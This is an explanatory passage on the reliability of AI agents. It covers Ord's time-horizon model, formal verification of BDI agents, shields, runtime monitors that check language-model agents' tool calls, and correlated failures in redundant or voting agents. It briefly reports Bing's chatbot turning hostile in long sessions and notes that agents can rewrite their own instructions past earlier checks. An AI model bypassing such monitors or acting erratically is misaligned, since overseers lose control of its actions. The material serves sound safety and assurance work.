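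Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability. Their results support a weaker claim, that reliability has improved less than capability. Across both benchmarks, success rates range from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, but the two scales aren't comparable. The worst agent already scores 0.69 for reliability, and the best is 58 per cent of the way from there to a perfect score, compared with 76 per cent for success rates. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. Capability and reliability rise together, partly because the Brier score rewards accuracy, but consistency lags behind.

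Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is nearly useless, and an agent that explores different routes to a solution may cope better with unexpected obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, and suggest that users leave out or reweight whatever doesn't suit their purpose. They also think the required level should depend on whether a person reviews the output. In their view, an agent that unpredictably fails one task in ten may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it works alone.

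That flexibility makes a single ranking less useful. The team acknowledges that its choice of metrics is subjective, that it tested only one *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and that its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. It also warns that agents may be less consistent in practice than in its tests, because developers sometimes need a temperature above zero to get the best results. A hospital would do better to test models on its own orders, running each several times, than to buy the top-ranked model.

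### Reliability over long tasks

Rabanser and colleagues stopped each run after ten minutes on GAIA and five on τ-bench, so their results don't cover agents that work for hours. Behaviour can deteriorate over a long session. When Microsoft previewed its Bing chatbot in 2023, its replies sometimes became hostile or emotional in long conversations, so Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

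In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of long tasks. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with length measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This is the constant failure rate of the lift controller again. If *T*₅₀ is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

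S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Researchers call *T*₅₀ the agent's 50 per cent *time horizon*. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon:

T₈₀ = T₅₀ × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 × T₅₀

The chance of success shrinks with each step of a task, much as it does with each repeated trial in pass^k. If a task has 12 steps, each with a 98 per cent chance of success, and any mistake makes the whole task fail, the agent completes it 0.98^12, or 78 per cent, of the time. With 24 steps, the rate falls to 62 per cent.

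METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, publishes estimates of both horizons, so Ord's model can be tested against them. Using its older set of tasks, METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Ord's model then predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. For the newer Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours or more, from which Ord's model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of at least 5 hours 9 minutes. METR's estimate was 3 hours 6 minutes.

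Both agents are therefore less reliable on shorter tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. The gap for Mythos Preview could be larger than these figures suggest, because 16 hours is only a lower bound. METR considers its current tasks unsuitable for measuring longer horizons. How well any such test works also depends on METR's method, because METR estimates both horizons from a single curve fitted to the results.

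One possible reason is that agents recover from mistakes, so an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the failure rate within each task were constant. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of 10 minutes on a third of tasks, perhaps those that involve reading diagrams, and of 20 hours on the rest. Its 50 per cent horizon over all tasks is then 8 hours 18 minutes. From that figure, Ord's model would predict an 80 per cent horizon of 2 hours 40 minutes, but the actual one is 13 minutes.

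These explanations call for different responses. If the agent recovers from mistakes, more time and better ways to check its work may help. If it fails on a particular kind of task, the operator should identify those tasks and keep the agent away from them, as with the steady agent above. Repeated runs of the same tasks can distinguish the two explanations, unlike overall horizons, because they show whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time.

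The invented hospital might want its dispatcher to succeed 99 per cent of the time, so neither horizon is strict enough. Under Ord's model, the 99 per cent horizon is about one seventieth of the 50 per cent horizon, or roughly 14 minutes for an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours. The results at 80 per cent suggest that even 14 minutes may be optimistic. To confirm a 99 per cent success rate on one kind of task with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 300 runs without a failure.

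## What formal verification can establish about an agent

Three hundred successful runs can support the claim that an agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but they don't show what it will do in a situation none of them included. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to check a program, or a model of one, against a specification. It can rule out a failure in every situation the model contains, including those nobody thought to test, though how useful this is depends on what the model leaves out.

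### Searching every state

In *model checking*, engineers describe a system as a set of states with possible steps between them. A program then searches the states for any that break a specified property.

Suppose two robots in the invented hospital, A and B, share a lift that has room for only one of them. A robot looks into the lift, gets ready if the other robot isn't there, and then drives in. In the model, each robot is outside, ready or inside, which gives nine states for the pair. The hospital wants to prove that the robots are never in the lift together. In *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, this is

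□¬(A_inside ∧ B_inside)

where □ means "at all times", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

The model checker starts with both robots outside, finds every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on, without exploring any state twice. After four steps it finds a violation. It reports the path there as a *counterexample*:

1. A sees an empty lift and gets ready.
2. B sees an empty lift and gets ready.
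3. A drives in.
4. B drives in, relying on what it saw earlier.

Tests could easily miss this fault, because it occurs only if B looks in the short interval between A's look and A's entry. The engineers can repair it by making robots reserve the lift, so that one can get ready only while the other is outside. The system can then reach only five states, and the robots are not together in any of them. Checking those five states proves the property for runs of any length.

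The repaired design still doesn't satisfy the property ◇A_inside, which means that A eventually gets into the lift. B could reserve the lift, ride, leave and reserve it again for ever. This endless loop is the counterexample, and the hospital needs a queue to prevent it.

Larger systems quickly become difficult to search. Ten robots with three conditions each have 59,049 combined states, and recording which of three floors each robot is on raises the number to about 3.5 billion. Engineers leave out details to keep the search manageable, but each omission can make the model differ from the hospital.

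### Theorem proving and probabilities

A *theorem prover* derives a property by logical deduction. For example, under the reservation rule, no robot holds the reservation at the start. If at most one robot holds it before a step, at most one holds it afterwards, because the lift never grants a reservation that another robot holds. Two robots can therefore never be in the lift together, however many robots the hospital has. A model checker would normally have to search again for each number of robots.

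But such proofs usually take a lot of skilled work. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues, describes a substantial example, in which Loos and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that cars with adaptive cruise control don't collide. They started with two cars in one lane and worked up to any number of cars and lanes. Their proof depends on a formula for a safe gap between two cars, based on both cars' speeds, how hard they can brake and how long they take to react.

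*Probabilistic model checking* attaches probabilities to the steps and calculates how likely the system is to reach a bad state. If the model leaves some choices open, the checker can use the worst ones to calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure.

Suppose there is a person in the lift on one in ten of a hospital robot's trips. The robot looks twice before entering, and each time its camera has a 2 per cent chance of missing the person. If the two misses are independent, the robot drives in on someone on 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 of its trips, or 4 in 100,000. Over 500 trips, the chance of at least one such event is about 2 per cent. But if the same glare causes both misses, the second look doesn't help, and the chance over 500 trips is 63 per cent. The checker would calculate either figure correctly, but it couldn't determine which model matches the real lift.

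This method also works for BDI agents. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes automatically translating an agent into the input language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. While running, the agent could also query the model to compare the likely consequences of its choices.

### Proving that an agent chooses well given its beliefs

A realistic model of a lift, with its glare and its passengers, is much harder to build than a model of a program. Dennis and colleagues therefore set out to prove something narrower. Instead of □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens, they check

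□B¬bad

where B means "the agent believes". The aim is to show that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. For the invented dispatcher, this could mean that it never sends a robot to a lift it believes to be full.

The method has four steps:

1. Engineers separate the BDI program that makes decisions from the software that controls the hardware. An "abstraction engine" between them turns measurements, such as fuel pressure, into beliefs, such as "thruster x is broken".
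2. They go through the code and list every belief that could arrive from outside.
3. Whenever the agent acts, a test environment supplies some combination of these beliefs, chosen at random.
4. A model checker called AJPF runs the agent with every possible choice, and checks the property on every path.

AJPF runs the agent's actual code, so there is no separate model of the program that might contain mistakes. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains that AJPF follows one path to the end, backtracks to try the alternatives, and saves work by recognising states it has already visited. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that because this checking happens before deployment, it doesn't slow the agent down in use.

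Dennis and colleagues tried the method on satellites that fly in formation. A satellite in low Earth orbit is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it must often handle problems alone. These satellites had thrusters on three axes, x, y and z, with two fuel lines each in case one broke. Some of the results, from a dual-core laptop, were:

| What the team proved | States | Time |
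|---|---|---|
| If planning and manoeuvres succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| If planning succeeds and any thruster may break, it eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| If planning and manoeuvres succeed, only thruster x may break, and switching fuel lines always repairs it, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
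| The lead agent, a separate program that gives the satellites their positions, never believes it has given two of them the same place in a line | 1,563 | 11 minutes |

The team wanted to prove the third result with breakages in all three thrusters, but the search became too large. Speed is still a weakness of AJPF, which *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) calls "particularly slow".

The proofs were still useful. The team had already tested the satellites in simulation and on hardware, and had used a program they called a "gremlin" to insert hardware failures, but model checking revealed situations in which the agent had no suitable plan. In one, a thruster broke after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre, and in another, a repaired thruster broke again.

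Users can also add behaviour that needs checking. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot assistant that lets users create new behaviours from existing ones, in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Researchers model-checked the robot's decisions and provided verification support for the behaviours users enter.

### Does this only move the difficulty into perception?

A sceptic could say that perception is the hard part of autonomy, and that a proof about an agent's beliefs doesn't address it. If a robot drives into a patient because it believes the corridor is empty, it still satisfies a property that only requires it to act correctly given its beliefs.

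The problem is even worse than that, because bad perception can make a proof easier. Dennis and colleagues verified a cruise control agent against the rule

□(A_accelerate → B_safe)

which means that whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. A car that always believes it is safe would satisfy this rule perfectly. So would a car that never accelerates.

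Dennis and colleagues reply that nobody can prove how the real world will behave. Modelling an agent together with its surroundings also requires assumptions, but these are built into the model, where users and even the modellers may not notice them. Their own method makes the assumptions part of the theorem. For example, they proved that a rescue robot searching a three-by-three grid will find a trapped person if its sensors and motors work correctly and the person stays still. Without the last condition the proof fails, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already searched.

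They also argue that engineers often already trust the control system, which leaves the question of whether the agent would decide as a human operator would if given the same information. A proof about the agent's beliefs addresses that question. The search also covers nonsensical inputs that a broken sensor might produce, such as a report that the driver is braking and accelerating at once.

This is a good defence of the method, but the sceptic's main point still holds. If 90 of every 100 collisions in the hypothetical hospital come from misperception, a perfect proof about decisions can prevent at most the other 10. The hospital would still know where to look for the cause of the rest. It would also need to have the abstraction engine checked separately, since that component turns a gap of 80 centimetres into the belief "safe".

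### How many paths would testers have to cover?

Engineers could also try to test everything a BDI agent might do. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) calculates how many tests this would take by counting *paths*, the different sequences of successful and failed actions that can occur while an agent pursues a goal.

In the model, each goal has *j* plans, each plan has *k* subgoals, and the tree of goals is *d* levels deep. If a plan fails, the agent tries another, as many BDI systems do. If a goal has two plans of one action each, *a* and *b*, the agent can succeed in four ways: *a* works, *b* works, *a* fails and then *b* works, or *b* fails and then *a* works. It can fail in two ways, depending on which plan it tries first.

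The numbers multiply at each level, because every way of carrying out one subgoal can combine with every way of carrying out the next. With two plans per goal and two subgoals per plan, their formulas give:

| Levels of goals | Actions in the program | Successful paths | Failed paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 62 | 6.3 trillion | 18.2 trillion |

At a thousand tests a second, covering every path through the program with 62 actions would take nearly 800 years. A program with three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and 363 actions has about 10^107 successful paths. Even if at most a tenth of the actions on a path can fail, about 10^48 successful paths remain.

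Most of this growth comes from the agent's ability to recover. Without it, the program with 62 actions has 128 successful paths and 614 failed ones. But recovery also makes the agent far more dependable. If each action in the program with 363 actions has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the agent fails to reach its goal 72 per cent of the time without recovery and 0.8 per cent of the time with it. Recovery helps less if the agent sometimes has no suitable plan left. If there is a 5 per cent chance of this each time it needs a plan, the failure rate with recovery rises to 12.8 per cent.

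Covering every path is a very demanding standard. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, also considered a much weaker one, in which the tests must take every branch in the program at least once. The program with 62 actions then needs only 141 tests. But software engineers generally regard branch coverage as the minimum, and it can miss faults that depend on what happened earlier. For example, a robot might handle a blocked corridor correctly on a fresh trip but not after two failed attempts to use the lift.

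By the weaker standard, BDI programs are not always harder to test than ordinary ones. An ordinary program with 62 statements and a realistic amount of error handling needs up to 122 tests, slightly fewer than the BDI program. But at 776 actions, the BDI program needs 1,585 tests, while the ordinary one needs up to 6,940.

Winikoff and Cranefield concluded that testing is probably not a feasible way to assure a whole BDI program. That is right if assurance means showing that no path is wrong, but tests can still establish a failure rate. The number of failure-free orders the hospital needs to support a given failure rate doesn't depend on how many paths the program has. Most of the trillions of paths are so unlikely that they hardly affect the rate, though they still matter if one of them could kill someone.

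A model checker can handle many paths by merging those that lead to the same state. The lift model has infinitely many paths but only five reachable states once robots can reserve the lift. Merging helps less with an agent whose beliefs record everything it has tried, because different histories lead to different states.

For language-model agents, even counting the paths may be impossible. *AgentAssay* (2026) treats a path as a sequence of actions and tool calls, and estimates the total number with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen:

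estimated paths = d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here *d* is the number of distinct paths seen, *f*₁ the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. If 100 runs produce 40 distinct paths, of which 24 occur once and 8 twice, the estimated total is 76, so the tests have covered about 53 per cent of them. If an open-ended agent takes a new path on every run, *f*₂ is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

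### Neural networks and shields

A neural network has no plans that an engineer can list. To verify one, engineers choose a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and try to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

For a hospital robot's camera software, X could contain every image that differs from a particular photograph by at most 1 per cent in each pixel. Y could contain every output in which "person" scores higher than any other label.

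A tiny network shows why such proofs are hard. Let *x* be how far a robot is from the middle of the corridor, from −1 to 1, and let the network calculate the size of its steering correction as

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation shows only that *y* is at most 2. This bound is too loose because the two terms can't both be large at once. If the verifier considers positive and negative values of *x* separately, it finds that *y* is at most 1 in each case, which completes the proof. But each unit of this kind can double the number of cases. With 50 units there may be up to 2^50 cases, or about a quadrillion, so verifiers try to split only where necessary.

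Even a successful proof covers only the inputs in X. Engineers can write a formula for the pictures close to a given photograph, but not for all pictures that contain a person. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its developers verified both the networks that interpret its sonar and parts of the complete control loop, but they still needed simulations and a way to account for uncertainty about the vehicle's surroundings while it was running.

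Engineers can sometimes avoid verifying the network by using a *shield*, a program that blocks any action after which the agent might be unable to avoid a bad state. Suppose a learning robot approaches the stop line in front of a lift. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by 1 metre per step, or keep it the same, then moves at the new speed. From a speed of 3, it needs another 3 metres to stop (2 and then 1), and from a speed of 2 it needs 1 metre.

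If the robot is 3 metres from the line at a speed of 2, the shield considers each option:

- At a speed of 3, the robot would reach the line and need 3 more metres to stop, so the shield blocks this.
- At a speed of 2, it would be 1 metre from the line and need exactly 1 metre to stop, so the shield allows this.
- At a speed of 1, it would be 2 metres away and could stop at once, so the shield allows this too.

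Whatever the robot learns about the two remaining options, it will not cross the line. On a wet floor, however, it may need two steps to lose the same amount of speed. The shield would then allow a speed of 2, and the robot would slide over the line even though the proof was correct for dry floors.

Similarly, the proof for the lift reservation doesn't depend on why a robot requests the lift, so it would remain valid if a language model replaced the hospital's BDI dispatcher, provided the model couldn't bypass the reservation. Barke and Murali make this point more generally by comparing a language model's random sampling to an operating system's scheduler, which also makes choices that programmers can't predict. Programmers get predictable results by restricting what the scheduler may do, without making it deterministic.

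### What a monitor can detect

A runtime monitor checks only the current run, so it doesn't need a model of every possible run. However, it can base its verdict only on what has happened so far. At any moment, the verdict on a property may be that the run has satisfied it, has violated it, or hasn't yet settled it either way.

If two hospital robots must never share a lift, a monitor can report a violation at once, but it can never confirm that they will always stay apart, because they might meet tomorrow. The monitor can confirm "this order will eventually arrive" on delivery, but it can never refute it, since a late order might still come. With a deadline, such as "within 15 minutes", the monitor can settle the question after 15 minutes at the latest. No finite run can confirm or refute "the robot will return to its charger again and again, for ever".

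Some properties concern more than one run. One requirement Barke and Murali list is that the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below a limit, and estimating that probability takes many runs. Another is that an agent's output doesn't depend on text from an untrusted source. To check this directly, testers need to change the text and see whether the output changes.

Physical measurements are often easier to monitor. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which a monitor checks the distance between a robot on an overhead gantry and a human worker. For language-model agents, the natural place for a monitor is between the model and its tools, where every action appears as a tool call. Barke and Murali give examples of rules that a monitor could check there:

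- An agent may delete only resources that it owns.
- A confirmation code must match the one from the earlier request, and the agent may not use it twice.
- A helper agent may not have permissions that its parent lacks.

The monitor has to check a call before the tool executes it. If it only reads the log afterwards, it can report that an agent has deleted a database but can't prevent the deletion. Barke and Murali also suggest checking whether the facts in the log so far justify the proposed action. This check could stop the invented dispatcher from assigning robot 4 as "nearest" before looking up where the robots are.

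Monitoring is especially useful for language-model agents because they can rewrite their own memory, plans and instructions. A check of those instructions before deployment may no longer apply an hour later, but a monitor can still enforce a rule about tool calls. A monitor also needs a safe way to respond to a violation. Blocking a duplicate refund is easy, but stopping a robot halfway through a lift door may cause a new problem.

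### What every proof takes for granted

A typical proof about an agent shows that if certain assumptions hold, a particular failure can't happen. The failure therefore requires at least one assumption to be false, which gives

P(failure) ≤ P(assumption 1 is false) + P(assumption 2 is false) + …

Suppose the invented hospital has proved that its robots never drive into an occupied lift as long as the camera is right, the reservation messages arrive and the brakes hold. If each assumption is false on at most 1 trip in 1,000, the robots drive into an occupied lift on at most 3 trips in 1,000. This bound holds whether or not the assumptions fail independently.

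The hospital still needs statistics for the camera, the messages and the brakes. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the camera is wrong on at most 1 trip in 1,000 takes the usual 2,995 trials without a failure. But the engineers can test the camera on a bench with recorded images, without running the whole delivery service, and they don't have to repeat the tests when only the dispatcher changes. Dennis and colleagues hoped to calculate such results directly, with theorems that assume sensors and actions are each right 98 per cent of the time.

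The match between model and reality is harder to express as a rate. The satellite proofs used the agent's real code, but they assumed that it reasons instantly, so its beliefs about the world could change only when it acted. If a real satellite's thruster breaks while the agent is still choosing a plan, the proof doesn't cover what follows. The proofs also excluded corrupted messages and malicious agents. Engineers can look for such gaps by comparing the model with logs from the real system, but the logs contain only what has already happened.

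If an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the specification is right, that figure is a degree of belief about a single document, not a frequency. The reservation property, for example, mentions only robots, so it allows a robot to drive in beside a patient's bed. Thousands of trips could pass without a recorded violation, because nobody has yet defined this as a violation.

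## Redundancy and failures that agents share

When engineers can't make a part reliable enough, they can add another that does the same job. This is called *redundancy*. How much it helps depends on whether the parts fail independently, which classical reliability usually assumes as its fifth premise.

If ten agents in the invented hospital handle each order in turn, and each independently gets its step right 98 per cent of the time, their reliabilities multiply like those of the lift's parts. The chain then gets about 82 per cent of orders right (0.98^10).

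Adding agents to a chain makes it less reliable, but adding them to a vote can make it more reliable. If three agents answer the same question and each fails with probability *p*, the majority fails when exactly two of them fail or all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

Three independent agents that each fail 10 per cent of the time therefore produce a wrong majority only 2.8 per cent of the time.

### Does the weakest agent decide?

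Farrell and colleagues remark that the least reliable component heavily influences the reliability of a system made of many parts. For a chain, this is true in one exact sense. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, use a classical result that holds however the parts' failures are related. If *m* parts have reliabilities p₁ to p_m, the reliability *R* of the chain satisfies

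max(0, p₁ + … + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ R ≤ the smallest p

A chain can never be more reliable than its least reliable part. For the ten agents above, *R* ranges from 80 per cent, if no two ever fail on the same order, to 98 per cent, if all ten fail on the same orders. Shared failures make a chain lose fewer orders, because an order that three agents mishandle is still only one lost order.

The least reliable agent in a chain may cause fewer failures than the others combined. In a chain of ten independent agents that must all succeed, if nine succeed 98 per cent of the time and the tenth 90 per cent, the chain succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Making the tenth agent perfect raises this to 83 per cent, while making the other nine perfect raises it to 90 per cent.

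The remark doesn't apply to votes. If three agents fail independently, two of them on 1 per cent of tasks and the third on 20 per cent, their majority fails on about 0.4 per cent, which is better than any of them alone.

### Some tasks are hard for everyone

A *common-cause failure* occurs when several components fail together because they share a weakness. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

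Programs don't have to share a component to fail together. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed that it is enough for some tasks to be harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that an agent fails on task *x*, and suppose that two agents work on it separately. They both fail on that task with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all tasks gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance. If the agents failed independently, only the first term would be there. The second is zero only if every task is equally hard.

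Suppose 90 per cent of tasks are easy, and an agent fails on them 2 per cent of the time, while it fails on the other 10 per cent of tasks 82 per cent of the time. Its overall failure rate is still 10 per cent. But the variance is 0.0576, so two agents both fail on 6.8 per cent of tasks instead of 1 per cent. A vote of three does hardly any better than one agent:

| Tasks | Share of all tasks | One agent fails | Majority of three fails |
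|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 10% | 82% | 91% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 9.3% |

Voting increases failures on the hard tasks because the majority outvotes the occasional agent that gets the answer right. Adding agents makes this worse. The overall failure rate is 9.6 per cent with five agents and approaches 10 per cent with very many.

This calculation assumes that the same tasks are hard for each agent. If two agents have different difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the covariance between θ_A and θ_B replaces the variance, and a covariance can be negative. If each agent's hard tasks were easy for the other, both would fail on 0.36 per cent of tasks, which is lower than if their failures were independent. So the case for using different kinds of agent depends on whether they have trouble with different tasks.

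### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *N-version programming*, several people or teams separately write programs from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, which decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with each other.

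Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out faults that many versions had in common. All 27 then processed the same million random inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed, or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But on some inputs as many as eight failed at once, and a statistical test rejected, at the 99 per cent level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The students had also given surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

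Voting still reduced failures. The average version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, while the average group of three failed on 4 in 100,000, about 17 times fewer. If the versions had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on at most about 1.5 inputs in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated their failure rate by a factor of more than 20.

The main critic was Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming and later the first author of the standard vocabulary of faults and failures. He and three former students argued that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" in a classroom, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Their own study used six versions, each in a different programming language. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, there was only one identical pair.

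Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that the other study had compared faults, whereas a vote depends on whether versions fail on the same input. In their own programs, apparently unrelated faults in different places had often caused failures on the same inputs. They also noted that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, had since tested 20 versions written by a method close to the one the critics recommended. Those versions didn't fail independently either, though groups of three failed about 30 times less often than single versions. Knight and Kelly both coauthored the group's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

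Knight and Leveson were more convincing on this point, but another objection is stronger. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, held that a vote produces a wrong result only if a majority of the programs give similar wrong answers, since otherwise the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard a program that aborted every time would be perfectly reliable.

Who is right depends on what the system can do when its versions disagree. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals and turned the signals red if the results differed, which could delay a train but not crash it. The hypothetical hospital could similarly pass an order to the pharmacist when its dispatchers disagree, if she has time to deal with it.

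Independence is also practically impossible to confirm for very reliable programs, as Butler and Finelli argued. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 demands, independence implies that both fail on the same demand once in 10 billion. Confirming this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 billion tests without a joint failure.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

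N-version programming was expensive because writing three versions cost about three times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply. Asking several models the same question is equally easy, but whether it helps depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

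*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

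This result bears on Joseph's objection, because models that give the same wrong answer produce no disagreement for the voter to detect. The result doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer keys, which would make two correct models appear to share an error.

Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A vote among accurate models can still be more reliable than a vote among weak ones, because accurate models make fewer mistakes. However, another accurate model may repeat a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

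The overlap also affects agents that check other agents. When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge the others, the judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked an answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

### Two agents on 6,000 tasks

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often pairs of agents fail together. They gave the agents retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and scored the results with ordinary code instead of another language model. In their main experiment, one agent handed its work to a second. The first always used Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, and the team varied the second, with 6,000 tasks for each pairing:

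| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both would fail if independent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 784 |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 131 |
| Different model, different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 107 |

The *odds ratio* is how many times higher the odds of the second agent failing are when the first has failed than when it has succeeded. It would be 1 if they failed independently. Using a different model reduced the ratio considerably, but choosing one from a different company made no further statistically clear difference.

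When at least one of the two agents running the same model failed, both failed 90 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent for two different models from the same company and 79 per cent for models from different companies. The same-company figure is lower mainly because that company's second model was weaker and often failed alone, so it doesn't show that choosing both models from one company is better.

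The handoff could explain part of the overlap, since the second agent is unlikely to succeed if the first gives it bad work. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller experiments in which the agents never saw each other's output. The weakest association in those experiments had an odds ratio of about 18.

Assuming that agents fail independently underestimated the reliability of the chain. Under that assumption, both same-model agents would have succeeded on 38 per cent of tasks, but they succeeded on 60 per cent. The same assumption overestimates the reliability of a majority vote. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with three copies of a model that each fail 39 per cent of the time. The majority would fail about 34 per cent of the time if the copies failed independently, but about 37 per cent if their failures overlapped roughly as much as the team measured.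 Using three copies instead of one would then lower the failure rate by only about two percentage points.

No hospital would deploy agents that fail on four tasks in ten, and better agents might behave differently. In a further test, the first agent used Grok 4.5, a much stronger model from xAI, and failed on only 1.7 per cent of 1,901 tasks. The published figures imply that the Mistral agent that followed also failed on all 33 or so of those tasks. Because the Mistral agent was working from Grok's output, this may show only that a weaker agent can't repair a stronger one's mistakes.

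### Bounds that don't assume independence

An engineer who doesn't want to assume independence can use the limits given earlier for a chain, but these are often too wide to help. If four agents each succeed 75 per cent of the time, the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 75 per cent.

Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range by measuring how often groups of agents succeed on the same tasks. A program searches every pattern of joint failures consistent with those measurements, allowing for sampling error, and reports the lowest reliability it finds. They tried this on four agents built on the same model, using 717 tasks. With only the success rates of single agents and pairs, they could guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that all four succeed at least 25 per cent of the time. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this guarantee to 41 per cent.

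All four succeeded on 53 per cent of the tasks. Counting those successes directly gives a lower limit of about 50 per cent, so the method is useful only if nobody has run the whole chain together.

Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence instead can make a system look more reliable than it is. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a case with three agents in which the standard model puts the chance that all three succeed at 39 per cent, when it is really 33. The model matches the success rates of every agent and every pair, so checking those rates can't expose the mistake. More data make the problem worse, because the margin of error shrinks around the wrong number. With 2,000 simulated tasks, the supposedly safe lower limit was above the true reliability in 198 of 200 trials.

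### A million steps without an error

Copies of a single model can nevertheless correct each other very well under the right conditions. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so an agent that made one mistake per 1,000 moves would make more than 1,000 mistakes on average.

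The team gave each move to a separate call of the model and repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one rival answer, the right one wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of two votes gives a 35 per cent chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of three gives a 99.9 per cent chance. The team used a lead of three and completed the puzzle with no errors.

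Bhardwaj and colleagues found that copies of one model fail together, but copies worked here because, in Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the moves hardly differed in difficulty. Every call received the same correct strategy, the positions of the discs and the previous move, and had to return only the next move and the new positions. When the team ran the model twice on 10,000 sample moves, it got no move wrong both times. Its mistakes came mostly from chance in sampling, and voting can remove such mistakes.

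The team also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair it. The error rate rose to about 10 per cent for answers longer than about 700 tokens, and without this filter the first two votes were both wrong on more moves. Even with the filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. If a wrong answer had been more likely than the right one on that move, further votes would only have made the error more likely.

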